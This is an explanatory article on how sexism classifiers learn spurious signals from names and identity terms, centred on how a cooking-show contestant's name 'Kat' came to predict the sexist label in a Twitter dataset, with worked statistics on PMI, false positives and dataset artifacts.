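# Names and identity terms as false signals of sexism in toxicity classifiers

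## How sexism classifiers learn from labelled messages

A sexism classifier is a program that labels messages as sexist or not, usually by giving each one a score between 0 and 1. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large for anyone to read. Some of their mistakes follow a pattern. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) reported that a classifier trained on an existing set of tweets marked the compliment "You are a good woman" as sexist, probably because of the word "woman".

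Newer systems still over-flag messages about women. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic YouTube comments. The model flagged a comment as sexist in which an Egyptian reminds a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three Egyptians who labelled the comment judged it not sexist.

When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless message, the message disappears or waits for a moderator, which hurts the writer first and then the people who would have read it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They found that it disproportionately flags LGBTQIA+ content, African-American English and slurs that a group has reclaimed, and that it mistakes counter-speech (replies that argue against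 abuse) for hate. For example, a woman who repeats an insult to object to it uses many of the same words as the person who insulted her.

### Sexism, hate speech, toxicity and incivility

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation on Preventing and Combating Sexism* (March 2019) contains the first internationally agreed definition of sexism. As quoted in Euronews' *How to fight sexism in the #MeToo era?* (2019), it covers any act, image, words or behaviour based on the idea that people are "inferior because of their sex". Dataset builders mostly limit the definition to women. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexism as any abuse of women, open or implied, based on their gender or on their gender combined with another identity. It reserves "misogyny" for expressions of hate, so "sexism" can also cover milder prejudice and belittling compliments.

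Hate speech is broader in one respect, because it can target any group. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, use the United Nations definition, under which hate speech attacks or disparages people "on the basis of who they are". They distinguish this from offence, which is a reader's reaction. In their view, a stereotype makes a statement hateful even if it offends no one.

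Toxicity is closer to rudeness. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion, and much of the field adopted that definition along with Jigsaw's tool. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.) Incivility is the loosest of the four terms. It roughly means offensive wording, whoever the target is, but *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) notes that its degree and type vary between datasets. That paper treats both hate speech and toxicity as forms of incivility. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) instead puts hate speech under toxicity, and criticizes the literature for using such terms interchangeably.

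It is cleaner to ask two questions about each message, as Samory, Sen and colleagues (2021) did in *Call me sexist, but*. The first is whether the message expresses a sexist opinion. The second is whether its wording is uncivil and, if so, whether it attacks someone because of their sex. "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", an example from Kirk and colleagues, is polite but sexist. "This woman is just stupid" is toxic and insults a woman, but the insult is not about her sex. Kirk and colleagues found that even their trained annotators sometimes labelled such attacks as sexist.

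When Samory and colleagues used Perspective's toxicity score to detect sexism in tweets, it did worse than every other method they tried. Sexist tweets with a kindly tone received lower toxicity scores than non-sexist tweets from a more hostile collection.

### From messages to labels

Building a classifier starts with collecting messages. Sexism is rare enough in ordinary traffic that a random sample would contain few examples to learn from, so researchers use focused sampling, which selects messages by keyword, topic or author to find more abuse. The tweets behind the "good woman" error came from searches for terms such as "feminazi". If the sexist examples come from one set of conversations and the harmless ones from elsewhere, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic without learning anything about sexism.

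Kirk and colleagues tried to spread this risk across six sampling methods, including sexist keywords, scores from existing classifiers, and cases where two classifiers strongly disagreed. They drew 20,000 entries from Reddit and from Gab, a platform popular with the far right. The sample still relied heavily on gendered words, because half the entries came from a method that combined toxicity-type scores with topical words such as "she" and "girl". Bazaid and Zubiaga instead searched for videos by subject, such as divorce, women driving and inheritance, so that sexist and harmless comments came from the same discussions. They then used a language model to screen all 77,603 comments and oversampled the ones it marked as sexist, which made up 16.8% of the comments collected and 41.9% of those sent for labelling.

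Next come the labelling rules. Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines describe eight types of sexism and, more unusually, five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist:

- praise of women
- neutral text
- criticism of a particular woman for reasons unrelated to her gender
- a woman's own account of mistreatment
- criticism of discrimination

A classifier that relies on words for women will get these cases wrong, and a dataset with few of them won't teach it to do better.

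In both projects, three annotators then applied the rules to each message. Bazaid and Zubiaga took the majority vote, while Kirk and colleagues sent a message to experts whenever the annotators disagreed on whether it was sexist. Annotators often disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga's were unanimous on 65.9% of comments, and the share that each of the three Moroccan annotators labelled sexist ranged from 33% to 55%.

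Researchers disagree about why annotators label the same message differently. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that whether a statement is sexist depends on a culture's norms, not individual taste, so an annotator without the relevant experience can be wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga treat much of the disagreement as real differences in judgement that a majority label hides. Both can be right about different messages. For a classifier, the pattern of the disputed labels matters more than their number. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise to what it learns, but if annotators habitually label any insult to a woman as sexist, the classifier will raise the score of every word that refers to women.

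Wording can sway annotators too. Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but" and found in a pilot that the phrase itself made annotators more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist, so they removed the phrase before labelling.

### Training and word weights

The simplest classifier in common use is a logistic regression on a "bag of words". It ignores word order and turns each message into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number $x_j$ may be 1 if word $j$ occurs and 0 if it does not. Many studies use TF-IDF values instead, which count a word for more when it is frequent in the message and rare in the collection. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight $w_j$, adds everything up with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

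$$p(\text{sexist}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

A positive weight makes the label "sexist" more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Raising $x_j$ by 1 multiplies the odds of "sexist" by $e^{w_j}$ if the other words stay the same.

Training means choosing the weights that best fit the labels. Suppose a dataset holds 500 sexist and 500 harmless messages, and a certain word occurs in 80 of the former and 20 of the latter. For a model that looks at this word alone, the best-fitting weight is

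$$w = \ln\frac{80/420}{20/480} \approx 1.52,$$

so the word multiplies the odds of "sexist" by about 4.6. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the word means or on why the counts came out as they did. (With thousands of words the weights also depend on one another, and most software adds a penalty that shrinks them towards zero.)

In the logistic regression that Samory and colleagues trained on tweets, the three highest weights were for "sexist" (3.83), "girl" (2.94) and "rt" (2.89), while "love" had a weight of −1.28. The term "rt" marks a retweet, which is not a sign of sexism.

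BERT, a transformer neural network, represents each word based on the words around it. Researchers take BERT, already trained on a large body of ordinary text, and fine-tune it by adding an output layer and continuing the training on labelled messages. It can learn that "not" changes the meaning of what follows, and it has no single weight per word to look up. But it still learns from the same labels, and so from the same skewed counts.

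A prompted large language model may be given few or none of the annotators' labels. The user gives it a definition of sexism and a message, perhaps with some worked examples, and asks for a yes or no. Its errors can then come from its earlier training, or from applying the definition differently than the annotators did.

### The threshold and the error measures

The system flags a message when its score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Bazaid and Zubiaga used 0.5 throughout. Users of Perspective often chose a threshold such as 0.7 ad hoc and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, frequently did not report it. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless messages but misses more sexist ones, so an error rate means little unless the threshold is also reported.

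Take 1,000 invented messages, 240 of them sexist, which is about the proportion in Kirk and colleagues' dataset:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Not sexist | 76 | 684 | 760 |

The 76 harmless messages that the classifier flags are false positives, and the 60 sexist ones that it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages flagged, 76 out of 760, or 10%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of sexist messages missed, 60 out of 240, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are sexist, 180 out of 256, or 0.70. Recall is the share of sexist messages caught, 180 out of 240, or 0.75.

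The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.73 for the sexist class and 0.91 for the non-sexist class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.82. Researchers prefer macro F1 to accuracy because the classes are unequal in size. On the test set of Kirk and colleagues, a program that labels every message "not sexist" has an accuracy of 76% but a macro F1 of only 0.43.

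Macro F1 does not show whether a classifier's errors are mostly false positives or missed sexism. On Bazaid and Zubiaga's combined test set, a bag-of-words logistic regression scored 0.702, AraBERT (an Arabic BERT model) 0.771 and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.799. The gap between the last two is so small that its statistical significance depends on how repeated runs are combined. Yet across the test sets, false positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, compared with 42–58% for the fine-tuned Arabic models, which were more likely to miss sexism that contained no open insult.

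### Artifacts and shortcuts

The retweet marker is an artifact, which is a pattern that comes from how people collected or labelled the data rather than from what the labels should capture. A model that relies on an artifact has learned a shortcut. Many papers use the term "spurious correlations", which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general.

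A classifier can score well by relying on artifacts in its data. Samory and colleagues tested a rule that involves no learning and marks a message as sexist if it contains a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress". On tweets from earlier studies, with their original labels, the rule reached a macro F1 of 0.73. They attributed this to how others had collected and labelled the tweets, which left the sexist and non-sexist tweets on different topics.

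Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because the test messages usually come from the same collection as the training messages and share its artifacts. Even when the test set includes messages that trigger these errors, there can be too few of them to change the overall scores much. Suppose 20 of the 760 harmless messages in the table mention one particular woman and the classifier flags 18 of them. The false positive rate for messages about her is 90%, while the overall rate is still 10%. Correcting all 18 errors would raise macro F1 only from 0.82 to 0.84.

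In a name artifact, the name of a particular person predicts the label. The best-known case is "Kat", the name of a television cooking contestant. Identity terms, such as "women", "gay", "Muslim" and "wife", name a social group or mark membership of one, and they can also become artifacts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two probabilities that help explain why names and identity terms call for different treatment. The probability of necessity is how likely the correct label is to change if another fitting word replaces the feature. The probability of sufficiency is how likely adding the feature is to produce the label in a message that lacked both.

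A contestant's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for sexism. Replacing it with another contestant's name does not change whether a message is sexist, provided the new name is also a woman's, since first names carry gender too. The word "women" can be necessary. In "Most women think superficially", an example from Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines, replacing "women" with "adverts" removes the sexism. But the word is far from sufficient, since "the bus was full of women" is not sexist. Because sexism is about gender, a classifier that ignored every word for women would miss much of the sexism it is meant to detect. In a skewed dataset, the weight of "women" is therefore partly legitimate and partly an artifact, and the weight alone does not show how large each part is.

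This makes both testing and repair harder. A tester can swap one name for another and check that the score doesn't change, but a necessary word has to stay while the rest of the sentence varies, and the new words may cause errors of their own. Joshi and colleagues had this problem with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs that shared most of their words but where the second sentence did not follow, the model was right 56% of the time on one test set and 94% on another. They also found that deleting a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, although the same kind of method works for irrelevant features. Their experiments used punctuation, negation and word overlap, not sexism, so applying the results to "women" is an inference, but they suggest that a remedy that works for a contestant's name could harm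 the classifier when applied to an identity term.

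## How a cooking-show contestant's name came to predict sexism

Kat and her partner Andre competed in the 2015 season of *My Kitchen Rules* (MKR), an Australian television show in which pairs of contestants cook dinner for each other and score the results. When a rival pair, Ash and Camilla, cooked, the four other teams gave them 6 or 7 out of 10, while Kat and Andre gave them 2. Viewers accused the couple of marking rivals down to stay in the competition, many of them on Twitter under the hashtag #MKR.

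*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) introduced a dataset of tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither, including some of these tweets. Researchers have reused the dataset many times, and it was used to train the classifier that flagged "You are a good woman".

### Collecting the tweets

Waseem and Hovy first searched manually for common slurs and terms used about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, and noted which expressions and topics recurred in the hateful tweets. One was #MKR, which they found "often prompts sexist tweets directed at the female participants". They then ran 17 search terms over two months. Some concerned women or feminism ("feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen"), others concerned race, immigration or Islam, and "MKR" was the only television show. The searches returned 136,052 tweets, of which they labelled 16,914: 3,383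 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

This is focused sampling, but the searches also returned harmless tweets, so the search terms appear in both classes. This safeguard seems to have worked for the show's hashtag. Although "#mkr" was the third most frequent word in the sexist class, at 1.57% of words, no part of "mkr" appears among the 20 character sequences that Waseem and Hovy's classifier associated most strongly with sexism, presumably because harmless tweets about the show carry the hashtag just as often. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found the show's hashtag or handle in about 13.6% of the sexist tweets and doubted that such a narrow topic could represent sexism on Twitter.

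"Kat" was the fifth most frequent word in the sexist class, at 0.57%, behind "not", "sexist", "#mkr" and "women". It appeared a little over a third as often as "#mkr", so very roughly 5% of the sexist tweets, or about 150, mention Kat.

Waseem and Hovy's classifier was a logistic regression that used sequences of one to four characters instead of whole words. The word "kat" therefore contributes "ka", "at" and "kat" as well as its single letters, and the weights of all these sequences add up. Among the sequences most indicative of sexism, "ka" ranked third and "kat" fifth. The other three in the top five were pieces of "sexist". The highest-ranked piece of "bitch" was tenth, and "girl" was twentieth.

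(Some of that weight may come from other words. "Katie", another contestant that season, also begins with "kat", and the classifier's input included users' profile descriptions.)

Waseem and Hovy noticed part of the problem, reporting a "sampling effect" in which viewers of the show wrote many of the sexist tweets. But sampling explains only why Kat's name is in the data. The name's association with the sexist class depends on how they labelled the tweets about her.

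### Labelling the tweets

The two authors did the first round of labelling themselves, using eleven criteria. A tweet is offensive if it:

- uses a sexist or racial slur
- attacks a minority, tries to silence it or negatively stereotypes it
- criticises a minority without a well-founded argument, by means of a straw man, or by blatantly misrepresenting the truth
- promotes hate speech or violent crime, defends xenophobia or sexism, or supports a hashtag such as #BanIslam
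- is ambiguous, touches on one of these topics and comes from an account with an offensive screen name

None of the criteria depends on whether a tweet insults a woman because she is a woman. Women evidently count as a minority on this list, so an annotator could read "attacks a minority" as covering any attack on one female contestant.

Klubička and Fernández called the criteria "quite broad and open to interpretation". Their main example was retweets, where someone who quotes a hateful tweet to object to it gets the same label as the person who wrote it. About 30% of the hateful tweets contain the marker "RT".

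An outside reviewer, a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, then checked the labels. Her agreement with the authors was high, with a kappa (κ) of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, a reviewer who starts from someone else's labels will probably change fewer of them than an independent annotator would. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and 98% of the reviewer's changes were to "neither".

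Waseem and Hovy quote two of the disputed tweets, both about the show. One tells a contestant that everyone else has fought hard too: "It's not just you, Kat." They had labelled it sexist because it singled out one woman. The reviewer took it as a comment on how hard the competitors had worked. Her reading looks right, since the tweet would make the same point if it named Andre instead.

The other tweet is "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR", which the reviewer also considered harmless, but the sexist label may have been right. Two other contestants that season, the promotional models Katie and Nikki, had served a deconstructed lemon tart, and "tart" is also an insult for a woman. Another tweet in the sexist class reads "Tarts for tarts ;)". Someone who had not followed the show could easily miss the pun.

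Waseem and Hovy write that in many cases without clear context, the reviewer tended towards "not sexist", while they themselves "preferred to annotate as sexist". They do not say how they settled these disagreements, but the lemon tart tweet is still labeled hateful in a public copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

### Tweets about Kat in each class

Hugging Face hosts several copies of this dataset, and samples from four of them contain 34 different tweets that name Kat. Two of the copies merge sexism and racism into a single label, but none of the tweets about her concerns race. The counts are as follows:

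| | Labelled sexist | Not labelled sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Names Kat without Andre | 12 | 5 |
| Names Kat and Andre | 0 | 17 |

The sample is small and not random. Most of the 17 tweets that name both Kat and Andre are hostile to the couple, yet none is labeled sexist. "Kat and Andre suck!!" is labeled harmless on Hugging Face, as is a tweet in capitals that begins by saying the writer hates them.

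Tweets that mention Kat without Andre are usually labelled "sexist", though it is hard to find a consistent rule. On Hugging Face, the sexist class includes "Is Kat Sideshow Bob's Love Child??" and a tweet that calls her a "#crazybitch". "How annoying is this Kat on #mkr" is labelled hateful, but "Why is Kat over there looking smug? She can't even cook" is not. Another copy on Hugging Face labels "can someone please punch kat" hateful, but not a tweet that consists of her name, a misspelt gendered slur and the hashtag, although the slur alone should have been enough under the first of the eleven criteria.

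Twelve of the 34 tweets (35%) are labelled sexist, compared with 20% of the whole dataset, so the name predicts sexism even though most of the tweets are not labelled sexist. A classifier could partly correct for this by giving "andre" a negative weight, but that would not help with a harmless tweet about Kat alone.

### The relabelling

Samory and colleagues labelled a sample of these tweets again, using a definition of sexism that they had developed independently of the data. They began with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes, such as the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory of 1996, which ask people whether they agree with statements about women and men. After they had removed duplicates and statements tied to one country, religion or point of view, 764 statements remained. From seven core questionnaires they derived a codebook with four kinds of sexist content:

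- expectations about how women or men should behave
- stereotypes and comparisons between the sexes
- endorsement of inequality
- denial that inequality exists, or rejection of feminism

Attitude questionnaires contain no insults, so Samory and colleagues added a separate question about wording, under which an insult counts as sexist only if it attacks someone because of their sex. Waseem and Hovy's criteria did not include this question.

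Five US crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated each message. A message counted as sexist if at least three found its content or wording sexist. Agreement was κ = 0.62 for content and 0.82 for wording. These figures use a different version of κ from the 0.84 figure, so they are not directly comparable with it.

The first row below comes from Waseem and Hovy's sexist class and the third from their "neither" class. The second comes from Jha and Mamidi's (2017) extension of the dataset, which collects examples of flattering or protective sexism.

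| Tweets | Original label | Rated | Judged sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | sexist | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| "Benevolent" | sexist | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| "Other" | neither | 678 | 8 (1%) |

When raters reassessed the sampled tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist, 59% lost the label. In one of them, the writer hopes that Kat "gets hit by a bus" and that the driver then reverses. The raters considered the tweet uncivil but not sexist.

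Where the new labels differ from the old ones, the new ones aren't necessarily right. As a check, Samory and colleagues had the crowdworkers rate the questionnaire statements too, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 743 of the 764. This is good evidence that raters can apply the codebook to general claims about women and men, but weaker evidence that they can apply it to insults to a particular contestant, because the questionnaires contain nothing similar.

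The raters also saw each tweet on its own, and a message with only two votes for "sexist" went into the non-sexist class. This procedure favours "not sexist" in doubtful cases, whereas Waseem and Hovy had favoured "sexist". The tweet "Yes, you put in the wrong way. Cue dumb blonde jokes" was labelled hateful in the first dataset but "not sexist" in a copy of the second on Hugging Face. It invokes a familiar stereotype about women, so the old label seems better by the codebook's definitions.

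### Why the weight changed sign

Samory and colleagues trained their logistic regression on the three groups of tweets with the new labels. The word "kat" had a weight of −1.07, and only "love" and "people" counted more strongly towards the non-sexist class. The model used TF-IDF values, so the effect of the name varies with the length and wording of the tweet. For example, a TF-IDF value of 0.5 for "kat" would cut the odds of "sexist" by about 41%.

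They attributed this to the many personal attacks on Kat that are toxic but often not sexist. (They describe her as a TV host, but she was a contestant.) Most of the name's link with sexism had come from attacks on her alone, and many of these were now classed as non-sexist, along with the complaints about the couple, which had never been labelled sexist. In samples of the new dataset on Hugging Face, all nine tweets that name Kat are marked "not sexist", and eight of them also name Andre.

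The relabelling may not account for the whole change, because the two models differ in other ways. Waseem and Hovy used character sequences, three classes and their full dataset, whereas Samory and colleagues used whole words, two classes of equal size and the additional "benevolent" tweets. Neither group trained the same model on both sets of labels, which would have isolated their effect.

The positive and negative weights on Kat's name are both artifacts, because mentioning her makes a message neither sexist nor harmless. A model trained on the first labels scores any message about her too high, which risks false positives, while a model trained on the second labels scores such messages too low and is more likely to miss a sexist one.

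Some of the new labels are already misses of this kind. A tweet in another copy on Hugging Face promotes a hashtag that replaces Kat's name with a gendered slur, and it is labeled "not sexist", although the codebook lists gendered name-calling as sexist wording. Raters may never have seen it, since Samory and colleagues had only 678 of the 7,960 "other" tweets rated. They found 8 sexist tweets in that sample and treated the whole group as non-sexist. At that rate, the group would contain about 94 sexist tweets.

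How much harm either artifact did is unknown, because neither paper reports false positive or false negative rates for messages that name Kat. Those rates can't be worked out from the word weights, since a message's classification also depends on its other words. When Samory and colleagues added counterfactual rewrites to the training data, "kat" was no longer among the five strongest non-sexist words, but this doesn't show how often the classifier made errors on messages that name her.

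### Attacks on one woman

Waseem and Hovy's labels can be defended even if not every tweet is sexist when read alone. Kat and Andre gave their scores together, and viewers were angry with both. Yet of the 34 tweets from the first dataset, 17 name Kat without Andre, and none names Andre without Kat. If an audience punishes a woman more than a man for something they did together, the abuse is gendered, even if each message could have been sent to anyone. Samory and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context such as who is speaking to whom and what came before.

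There are other explanations. Kat may have said more of the unpleasant things on screen, or the producers may have chosen to show her saying them (one Twitter user wondered about "tv editing"). To find out, someone would have to compare her treatment with that of a man who behaved the same way on the same show, and neither paper does this.

Even if the pattern is real, a sexism label on each message is a poor way to record it, because the classifier processes each message separately from the hundreds of others. If annotators label "How annoying is this Kat" as sexist because of everything else people are writing about her, her name is the only part of the text that carries this information, so the classifier will learn to associate the name with sexism. It will then be more likely to flag supportive messages that mention her, and it won't help protect the next contestant viewers turn against.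 A moderator who wants to catch such campaigns would do better to label hostility and its target separately, then compare how much hostility women and men receive.

### The same labelling problem in 2023

Kirk and colleagues took much more care over their labels. They recruited 19 annotators who all identified as women and had passed a 200-message screening test. Their published analysis of the remaining errors shows that insults to individual women still caused trouble.

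The ten best systems in Kirk and colleagues' competition all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test messages, and 38.3% of these mistakes were false positives. The figure was 89.1% for the top three systems in HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied and subtle sexism in their own data, which is easier to miss.

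Two of the authors then reread 100 of the messages that all ten systems had got wrong. In 76 cases they upheld the label, and in 24 they decided that the annotators had been mistaken. In 17 of those 24, the annotators had marked a sexist message as not sexist, typically because it presented a stereotype as speculation. In the other 7 they had marked a harmless message as sexist, and the paper describes these as attacks on individual women that have nothing to do with gender. (The paper prints 29% next to the 17 and 71% next to the 7. The two percentages are almost certainly swapped, since 17 out of 24 is 71%.)

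Seven messages are too few to estimate how often this happens. According to the paper, label errors are probably more common among these difficult messages than in the dataset as a whole. The selection also misses some errors, because the inspection covered only messages that all ten systems classified differently from their labels. If the annotators had consistently mislabelled a certain kind of insult, the systems would have learned to do the same, and those messages would have counted as correct.

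The researchers considered 9 of the 24 corrections a possible grey area. They found criticism of individual women especially hard to judge, because without context they often could not tell whether the writer objected to what a woman had done or was using her as a scapegoat for sexist views.

Of the 76 upheld labels, 24 were false positives by the systems, and one recurring type was criticism of an individual woman's actions. The paper's example is about a woman who lost her friends over a man, and it ends with "Women can be dumb." Kirk and colleagues count it as not sexist, although their definition of sexism includes negative generalisations about women's intellect.

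## What word counts reveal about skewed datasets

Counting how often each word appears under each label is the easiest way to look for artifacts, because it needs only the dataset. In an invented dataset of 10,000 messages, annotators labelled 3,000 (30%) sexist. A woman's name appears in 200 messages, and 140 of those (70%) are labelled sexist.

### How a skewed count produces false positives

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word $w$ and a class $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

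$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The second form is easier to use. It divides the share of messages containing the word that are sexist by the share of all messages that are sexist, then takes the base-2 logarithm. For the name, this gives $\log_2(0.7/0.3)\approx 1.22$. A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about the label, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

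To work out the effect on a classifier's score, it is more convenient to use the likelihood ratio. The name occurs in 140 of the 3,000 sexist messages (4.67%) and in 60 of the 7,000 harmless ones (0.86%), so it is about 5.4 times as common in the sexist class. By Bayes' rule, the name multiplies the odds of "sexist" by that ratio, provided that it and the other words count as independent evidence. Suppose the other words alone would give a message a score of 20%. Adding the name gives

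$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 5.44\approx 1.36,\qquad \frac{1.36}{1+1.36}\approx 0.58.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now flags the message. The same happens to every message that would otherwise score between about 16% and 50%. (A logistic regression trained on this name alone would arrive at a similar multiplier, 5.7. One trained on all the words might give the name more or less weight, depending on which words accompany it.)

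Within the dataset this is a good bet, since 70% of the messages that name her are sexist. On a platform where only 2% of such messages are sexist, it is a terrible one. Assume that the classifier catches 90% of the sexist messages about her and wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones:

| | Sexist messages | Flagged | Harmless messages | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 140 | 126 | 60 | 24 | 84% |
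| Platform | 20 | 18 | 980 | 392 | 4% |

The error rates are the same in both rows. Only the mix of messages has changed, and the classifier now flags about 22 harmless messages for every sexist one. Even if it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless messages, its precision would be only 16%.

A share as low as 2% is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022. Hate speech of all kinds made up 0.7% on average, and less than 2% in each of the eight languages and four countries they covered. They then tested public classifiers. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

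Artifacts explain at most part of that gap. Any imperfect classifier loses precision when hate becomes rarer, and Tonneau and colleagues found another cause: on average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

### Which correlations count as artifacts

A word that appears only once, in a sexist message, gets a PMI of $\log_2(1/0.3)\approx 1.74$, which is the highest value possible in this dataset and exceeds the name's 1.22. A strict ranking by PMI therefore starts with a long list of rare words and typing errors, so researchers usually leave out words below some arbitrary minimum count.

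Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that takes frequency into account:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word appears, $\hat p$ is the share of those appearances that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The invented name scores 12.3, and the word that appears once scores 1.5. Testing thousands of words will produce some high scores by chance, so the threshold has to be high. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, their correction sets it at about 5.

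Gardner and colleagues define a "competency problem" as a task in which no word by itself gives any information about the label, and they argue that every language-understanding task should count as one. In film reviews, for example, the word "amazing" usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, and judges the whole sentence. If a model can succeed on a dataset by spotting "amazing", its score doesn't prove that it understands the reviews.

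They also offer a simple model of how artifacts arise. Suppose a word is equally common in both classes, but whoever builds the dataset rejects each harmless message containing it with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the remaining messages with the word, the sexist share is $1/(2-r)$. With no rejection it is 50%, and with $r=0.57$ it reaches 70%. Collecting more messages in the same way does not help, because the share still converges to $1/(2-r)$ rather than 50%.

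Models do learn such patterns. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. For another model, trained on about a hundredth as much data, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

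A high $z$ is evidence that a correlation exists, not that it is large. If a common word appears 10,000 times and 33% of those appearances are in text labeled sexist, instead of the expected 30%, its $z$ is 6.5, although its PMI is a negligible 0.14. In SNLI, for example, two of the strongest "artifacts" were the common words "for" and "to".

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Jacob Eisenstein objected that the claim groups very different correlations together. Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in a dataset that contains "the pizza was amazing". Some reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only the correlation with "pizza" looks like an artifact.

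Eisenstein also showed how demanding the competency condition is. For no word to predict the label in a toy language of short food reviews, reviewers must like every dish equally and phrase exactly half of their verdicts as negations, such as "wasn't disappointing" for praise. Real language never meets such conditions, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. Correlation is necessary but not sufficient for an artifact, and telling which correlations will fail in other data requires knowledge of the subject.

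Eisenstein's objection seems right for practical purposes, and the two sides disagree less about names than about other words. Eisenstein writes that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who the actors are. Likewise, whether a comment about a show is sexist should not depend on which contestants it names. The word "women" is a harder case, because Joshi and colleagues point out that neither the competency condition nor a rule that replacing a word must leave the label unchanged holds for words on which the label depends.

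Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the only aim is to classify reviews accurately. A moderator might defend relying on "women" in the same way, but that defence requires the word to be about as predictive on the platform as in the dataset. This is usually not the case when people have built the dataset by searching for abuse.

### Football in a dataset of abuse

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) used PMI to explain a suspiciously good result. They compared six datasets, naming five after their first authors and one after Kaggle, the competition site that hosted it. The "Waseem" dataset is Waseem and Hovy's collection with the sexist and racist tweets merged into one abusive class.

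Three of the six datasets began as random samples, and their builders then raised the share of abuse, for instance by adding posts from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The builders of the other three used a more drastic form of focused sampling by choosing topics or search terms likely to attract abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier, FastText, on each dataset. They used tenfold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating until every tenth had been used for testing.

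| Dataset | Source | Posts | Sampling | Abusive | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 0.882 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 0.873 |
| Razavi | mixed | 1,525 | boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 0.833 |
| Warner | mixed | 3,438 | by topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 0.718 |
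| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | by topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 0.805 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | by topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 0.704 |

Abuse without abusive words, such as a stereotype or a sarcastic remark, should be harder to detect. The scores mostly follow that pattern, but Waseem is an exception. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain an abusive word, yet the classifier did nearly as well on it as on Razavi.

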